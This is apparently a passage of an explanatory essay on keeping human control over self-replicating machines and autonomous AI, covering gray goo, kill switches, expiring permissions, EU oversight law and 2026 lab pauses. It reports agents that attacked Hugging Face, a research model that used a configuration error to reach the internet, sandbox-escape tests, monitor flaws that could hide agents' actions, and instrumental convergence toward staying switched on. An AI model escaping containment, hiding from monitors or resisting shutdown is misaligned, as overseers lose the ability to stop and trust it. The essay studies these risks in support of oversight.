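Drexler called this "gray goo", although he didn't expect the machines to be gray or gooey. He chose the name to emphasize that something could win an evolutionary competition without being valuable.

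In his best-known example, a replicator floating in a bottle of chemicals takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself. After ten hours there have been 36 doublings, so the number of replicators is

2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler wrote that self-copying machines in a bottle of chemicals would outweigh the Earth in less than two days if the chemicals didn't run out long before then. He was illustrating the limits of exponential growth as well as its speed. Elsewhere in the book, however, he wrote that artificial bacteria could reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days.

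Energy makes that very unlikely. Robert Freitas, who had worked on NASA's lunar factory, published the first detailed analysis of the idea in 2000. He assumed that building a kilogram of replicators out of living matter would take about 100 million joules, nearly all of which would end up as heat. If their mass doubled every 1,000 seconds, each kilogram would give off

0.693 × 100,000,000 / 1,000 ≈ 69,000 watts

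which is nearly 50,000 times as much as a kilogram of human body. About 1.7 billion tonnes of replicators would produce as much heat as all the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. At that point they would weigh less than 1% as much as all living things, so they would probably cook themselves long before they had eaten the rest.

The replicators would also have trouble finding enough energy. Burning a kilogram of dry plant matter releases about 18 million joules, so they would have to burn more than five kilograms to build one kilogram of new replicators. Solar power would be even slower once they had covered the ground. A square metre of land receives about 200 watts of sunlight on average. At 20% efficiency, that gives 40 watts, enough to build one kilogram in about a month, and the replicators couldn't speed this up by piling on top of one another.

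Freitas calculated that replicators could consume the biosphere in about 20 months if they worked slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4 °C. Faster replicators would give off more heat, which would make them easier to detect. Twenty months is alarmingly short, but it would give people time to notice and respond. Heat would also limit the tiny machines in Davidson and Hadshar's third stage, which are supposed to double in number within days or weeks.

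Nobody has built the first replicator, and the chemist Richard Smalley argued that the laws of chemistry rule out machines like those Drexler imagined. Britain's Royal Society concluded in 2004 that self-replicating machines were too far off to concern regulators. That year Drexler said he wished he had never used the term "gray goo", because it had scared people away from ordinary nanotechnology. He and Chris Phoenix also argued that manufacturers would have no reason to make replicators that could survive on their own, since fixed machines in a small factory would be simpler and more efficient. This makes an accident much less likely, but somebody could still build such replicators as a weapon, and Drexler considers arms control a far bigger issue than accidental goo.

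### Would machines carry on without their owners?

Ordinary machines don't want anything. If the owner of a dark factory died, the machines might finish the current order, but they would stop when the metal ran out. People often raise this point against arguments like these, but it doesn't answer Kulveit and colleagues, because in their account the owners are still alive and ordering more machines.

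An AI agent might keep running because of a goal that people had given it. An agent can't finish a long task if somebody switches it off, so staying on is useful for almost any goal, even if the agent places no value on its own survival. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence. But not every agent tries to stay on; the agents that attacked Hugging Face apparently made no effort to do so.

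Selection doesn't require a goal. When a reader of *The Control Problem* wrote that machines' physical needs would give them a motive to take over the Earth, Ellen rejected the word "motive". He pointed out that small dinosaurs had no motive to turn the hair-like growths on their front legs into feathers. The animals whose growths happened to be more useful left more descendants. A computer worm also spreads without a motive, and the versions that spread furthest are the ones antivirus programs miss. This argument applies only to things that copy themselves with inherited differences, so it doesn't apply to a dark factory that makes pumps.

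Some software already keeps running without having a motive to do so or having evolved to. If Kubernetes were set to keep ten copies of a web shop running, it would restart any that crashed, even if nobody were left to use the shop. It would stop only when the power failed or the last servers broke down.

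## How can people keep control of systems that run by themselves?

An operator can shut down the web shop just by changing the number of copies Kubernetes maintains from ten to zero. The controllers then remove the copies as reliably as they used to restart them. This works because the designers let people change that setting, and because losing a web shop does little harm. Neither condition is certain to hold for a factory that copies itself or for software that runs a power grid.

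### Machines that can't do without people

Designers can also use vitamin parts as a safeguard, because a factory that needs them has to stop copying itself when people stop sending them. Freitas and Merkle call a design a vitamin architecture if its machines need parts or energy from outside, and a broadcast architecture if they need instructions from outside.

One of Freitas and Merkle's examples combines the two. Tiny robot arms on two surfaces assemble more arms, and the number doubles each round until the arms cover both surfaces. The arms need ready-made parts, outside power, and signals from a computer that coordinates their movements. Freitas and Merkle call this system "inherently safe". An arm that fell on the floor would have no parts, power or instructions, so it couldn't build more arms.

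Biologists have tested this kind of dependence more thoroughly than engineers have. In 2015 a group at Harvard redesigned several essential proteins in the bacterium *E. coli* so that they worked only with an artificial amino acid. The group then grew up to a trillion cells without the amino acid and found no survivors. The experiment could have detected about 2.2 escapes per trillion cells. That is a very good result, but a tonne of bacteria contains about 10¹⁸ cells, so

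possible escapes = 10¹⁸ × 2.2 × 10⁻¹² ≈ 2.2 million

would still be consistent with it. The larger the population, the stronger the evidence has to be.

Nanotechnologists have proposed similar rules for machines. According to Freitas and Merkle, members of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, discussed regulation throughout the 1990s, which led to a set of guidelines in 1999–2000. The guidelines, which have no legal force, say that nobody should build replicators that can copy themselves in a natural environment. They also recommend encrypting a replicator's instructions so that any copying error scrambles the whole blueprint, which would prevent most of the random changes that evolution needs.

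In *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (2003), Phoenix and Treder proposed a fairly large, self-contained factory under central control, preferring to avoid free-standing replicators altogether. Phoenix and Drexler developed the idea in *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004), arguing that such a factory needn't be able to move, feed on natural resources or mutate. They also wanted a ban on building anything like a dangerous replicator, since a safe design doesn't stop somebody else from choosing an unsafe one.

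### Who controls the seed?

The most detailed early plan for managing self-copying factories came from a member of NASA's lunar team, von Tiesenhausen (1982), in *Management and Control of Self-Replicating Systems*. He describes a "seed" factory whose copies spread into a field of identical factories. The plan has several features that look like safeguards:

- The seed gives its copies only the programs they need to run themselves, and keeps the supervisory program.
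- Controls for the whole field track the number of factories and end growth when the field reaches its planned capacity.
- If a copying error changes a factory's instructions, the field's controls can reprogram it.
- An optional "intelligent" system can reason about new situations, but it has no access to the system that regulates each factory's vital functions.

However, these features make the copies depend on the seed rather than on people. Von Tiesenhausen ends with a list of open questions, including how much people would intervene, at what points and in what form. He was mostly trying to keep the factories working, and some of his choices would make them harder to stop.

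One design rule for a self-running factory is that its first responsibility is to keep itself fully functional, which normally overrides any other requirement. Another is that it ignores outside signals below a set threshold so that they can't disrupt its work. In an emergency, it raises the thresholds for unrelated signals until it has finished responding. But an order to stop is also an outside signal, and people would be most likely to send one in an emergency. The order would need its own channel, which no threshold could block.

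Von Tiesenhausen also suggests that a factory could dismantle its copying equipment once it had made enough copies, and recycle the parts. This would be a much stronger safeguard than a line of software. But he wants the factory to be able to turn part of its production plant back into copying equipment if more growth is needed, which removes most of the protection.

### Why designers would remove the dependence

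A dependence on people has a cost even when nobody uses it to stop anything. Suppose that one country's factories double in number every 12 months, while a rival's have to wait a month for imported parts each time, so that they take 13. From one factory each, after ten years they would have

2^(120/12) = 1,024 and 2^(120/13) ≈ 600

The rival could catch up by learning to make the parts itself, and it would have more reason to do so if the supplier threatened to withhold them. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, and in 2024 China set up a fund of 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, for its own chip industry. China had wanted to make its own chips long before 2022, but the restrictions probably strengthened the case for the fund.

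Operators remove small dependences too, simply because they are a nuisance, as the GPU licences were on the Korean training cluster.

Competition doesn't always favour independent machines, as Phoenix and Drexler's case for fixed machines shows. The pressure towards independence is stronger for a whole industry, where each import is a possible bottleneck. Machines designed to be dependent therefore seem most likely to stay that way where independence would make them worse at their job. Elsewhere, keeping them dependent probably requires an agreement between competitors and some way of checking that they comply.

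### Stop buttons and permissions that run out

An emergency stop on a factory machine either cuts the power at once or brings the machine to a controlled halt first. The second is safer for a robot arm that would drop a heavy casting if it lost power. Some systems can't halt completely. A nuclear reactor can end its chain reaction within seconds, but its fuel still gives off heat, initially about 7% of full power, and needs continued cooling. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down as designed when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then disabled their cooling, and three of them melted down.

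For software that copies itself, the stop also has to reach every copy. If a shutdown command works on each agent with a probability of 99.9%, and there are 700 agents, then

chance of stopping them all = 0.999⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 50%

if the failures are independent. This matters little for agents that can't start new copies, but one survivor that could do so might undo the whole shutdown.

Another approach is to give a system permission to run for a limited time, so that it halts unless somebody renews the permission. In 2024, researchers at RAND described a version called offline licensing, in which an AI chip would do only a certain amount of computing before it needed a new licence. People could then stop the chip by withholding a new licence, without having to find the chip or send it a message. Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, argued in 2025 that kill switches in chips would give hackers and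 hostile governments something to attack. The objection seems fair, because someone with a stolen licensing key could keep chips running that their owners wanted to stop, and a flaw in the licensing system could shut down chips that hospitals were using.

Railways have long used this kind of device. A train driver may have to hold down a pedal, and the train brakes if the driver collapses and lets go. In January 2003, a driver near Waterfall, south of Sydney, had a heart attack at the controls. The inquiry concluded that the weight of his legs had probably held the pedal down. The train left the track at high speed, killing him and six passengers. Requiring a manager to approve an AI system's licence every morning would likewise provide little control if the manager did so without looking.

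The length of the permission involves a trade-off. Shorter permissions let people stop a system sooner, but they give people more chances to forget:

accidental stops per year = renewals per year × chance of missing a renewal

If people miss one renewal in 10,000, a system that needs its permission renewed every hour will stop by accident nearly once a year, while one that needs it renewed daily will do so about once every 27 years. The right length for a permission also depends on how fast the system grows. A factory that doubles every year would grow by only 6% on a one-month permission. Drexler's replicator, which doubles every 1,000 seconds, could double 86 times in a day if its materials lasted.

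### Carrying on by hand

People will be slow to stop a system if they can't manage without it. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Hospitals postponed operations and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. A deliberate shutdown of the same computers would have done similar damage.

This changes the decision facing anyone who suspects that a system has gone wrong. If a stop would prevent all of the harm, stopping makes sense when

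chance that the danger is real > cost of stopping / harm prevented

If a system might cause $10 billion of harm and stopping it would cost $10 million, a 0.1% chance that the danger is real is enough to justify stopping it. If stopping it would cost $1 billion, the chance has to be at least 10%. As more hospitals and grids rely on a system, stopping it costs more, so its operators need to be surer before they act and will probably investigate for longer first. Knight's engineers hesitated for most of an hour over a router, even though no lives depended on it.

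Stopping an automated system does less harm if people can do its work by hand. In December 2015 hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored the supply within about six hours. They could do this because the substations still had manual switches and the companies still employed people who knew how to use them. A company that is cutting costs will be tempted to get rid of both, especially if decades pass without an emergency. Even if it keeps them, Bainbridge's point about fading skills suggests that staff who never practise manual operation may be unable to do it when needed.

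Designers can also build a system so that people can shut it down one section at a time. A grid operator who can disconnect the software from one region, and run that region by hand for a day, risks much less than one who must switch off everything. Hospitals prepare for power cuts by keeping generators and testing them regularly. Preparing to lose an AI system would be harder, because the backup might have to do the work of hundreds of people.

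### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help to keep electricity and water supplies safe, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves oddly, override its output, and stop it with a button or similar control that leaves it in a safe state.

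These duties were due to start in August 2026, but a law known as the Digital Omnibus delayed them. The law came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), legislators said they delayed the duties because technical standards weren't ready and countries were late in setting up enforcement authorities. FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, lists human oversight among the postponed duties.

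| Rule | Applies to | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Stand-alone systems, including critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery Regulation | New machines, including autonomous ones | 14 January 2027 | 20 January 2027 |

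Legal 500 explains that the AI Act covers a high-risk system already on the market before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company that installs software in November 2027 to manage a power grid could therefore run it for years without meeting Article 14, though special rules apply to systems for public authorities.

The Machinery Regulation deals with autonomous machines more directly. It requires most machines to have an emergency stop, and releasing the button must not restart them. A machine whose behaviour changes as it learns must stay within its defined task and area of movement, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Where relevant, driverless mobile machines need a supervision function that lets a person remotely receive information from the machine, start or stop it, and move it to a safe position. The machine must not be able to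 operate unless this function is active.

It is less clear how the two laws fit together. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes that the Omnibus also amended the Machinery Regulation. According to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, the provisional deal in May exempted AI in machinery from following both sets of rules. But FEDIL's summary still lists machinery among the products coming under the AI Act in August 2028. A manufacturer would need to check the final text of both laws.

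### Can a legal duty make people pay attention?

The stop button is the easier part of Article 14 to enforce, because an inspector can test it. Oversight also depends on a person noticing that something is wrong, which the volunteers in the flight-simulator experiment often failed to do. Under the law, overseers should be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, but knowing about the bias may not remove it. In 2022 the legal scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them.

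Green also worried that such policies make governments more comfortable with flawed software, because there is somebody to blame when it goes wrong. Similarly, a company that hired one person to watch 50 control screens might satisfy a careless inspector while adding almost no safety.

Authorities could instead measure whether oversight works. At many airports, software inserts fake images of weapons into X-ray scans and records how many the security staff notice. A power company could plant harmless false readings in the same way. If its staff caught only a third of them, the company would know it needed fewer screens per person or an automatic cut-off. Planted faults would also keep staff alert by making faults less rare.

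Article 14 of the AI Act would have done little about the Hugging Face attack, because the Act exempts research and testing that happens before an AI system goes on the market, and OpenAI's research model wasn't on the market.

### When the AI companies stopped training

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work after losing control of agents. OpenAI said in August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. This form of training rewards a model for successful attempts. Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

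OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

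The pauses show that a company can stop its most advanced training for a week or two. The September pause was easier than most stops would be, because it covered training and OpenAI's internal use of its frontier models, so presumably few customers noticed. OpenAI also decided when to stop and when it was safe to start again. A company that was running out of money, or believed a rival was about to overtake it, might decide differently.

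Outside checks are useful because they can uncover new weaknesses in a developer's safeguards. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents and found several new weaknesses. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness affecting its live safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

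### Evaluators inside the building

In September, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same. The two programmes turned out quite differently.

Anthropic announced in October that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff have offices, company computers and access to roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. They can publish without the company's approval, apart from limited redactions of information such as customer data. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the firm they are evaluating.

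OpenAI named four groups in November, each with a narrow job: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

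Critics say this falls well short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, and that only two groups seem allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack before the company fired him, called the promise an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

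The missing messages matter because they can show what one team knew and another didn't. Before the Hugging Face attack, one team at OpenAI had seen warning signs that another team didn't know about. An assessor who could read what both teams wrote might have made the connection, but one who had only the model and its test results probably couldn't have.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad that the programme exists and thinks OpenAI picked credible partners, but he says it doesn't meet the September pledge. Apollo has at least secured the right to explain publicly how its access was limited, so readers can judge how much to trust a clean report. Neither programme's published terms appear to let the evaluators halt anything. They can find a problem and tell the public about it, but the company still decides what to do and whether to invite them back.

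### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed a one-page agreement with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) sets out its four layers:

1. Internal controls check that models don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work, and fixes any problems.
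3. An outside auditor assesses them independently.
4. An independent committee of the company's board reads the audits and enforces repairs.

The layers are sensible, and the accord covers training as well as finished products, which Article 14 doesn't. But the companies joined voluntarily, and the accord has no formal means of enforcement. Only the last layer can compel a company to do anything, and it consists of the company's own directors. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord has a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells audits of this kind, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is reasonable. In the 2000s, credit-rating agencies gave top ratings to many bad mortgage investments while the banks selling those investments paid the agencies' fees.

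The accord had no public timetable until 3 December, when officials met the companies again. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. After those deadlines, it will be clear whether the companies have set up the layers, but judging whether the layers work will take longer and depends on what the auditors publish.

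Governments have stronger powers under existing law. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, is investigating several AI companies and will probably demand documents and testimony. California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has yet tested these allegations. Lawsuits usually come after the damage, so they help mainly by giving companies a reason to be more careful next time.

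### Counting the people AI still needs

All of these safeguards are easier to introduce while AI depends on human labour, so it would help to know how quickly that dependence is shrinking. Cotra's proposal to count the people behind the AI supply chain could serve as an early warning, provided that governments decide in advance what number should worry them. The warning has to come early enough for them to act:

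warning level = danger level × 2^(years needed to respond / years for the number to halve)

Suppose the danger level is 3,000 people, and governments would need three years to agree on and enforce new rules. If the number of people AI needs halves every year, the warning should come at 24,000 people (3,000 × 2³). If it halves every six months, the warning should come at 192,000 (3,000 × 2⁶).

The number could also fall too suddenly for this to work. One good general-purpose robot design might replace workers in thousands of scattered jobs within a few years, after decades in which the number hardly changed. So it would make sense to also track the causes, such as how long robots last between repairs and how long each kind of plant can run unattended. To measure the latter without risk, power companies could have staff record, for one shift a month, which alarms the software would have handled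 correctly and which needed a person, while still answering all of them.

Companies might not report these figures honestly. If a low number brought in regulators, companies that now boast of needing few people would have a reason to exaggerate how many they needed, perhaps by keeping staff who did very little. Inspectors would have to observe some plants themselves.

A head count also measures only labour, so regulators would need a separate measure of human direction, such as how long it takes people to stop a system safely and get essential services running without it. The only reliable way to measure this is to shut down one section at a time and run its services without it, repeating the test every year or so as the system changes and experienced workers retire.
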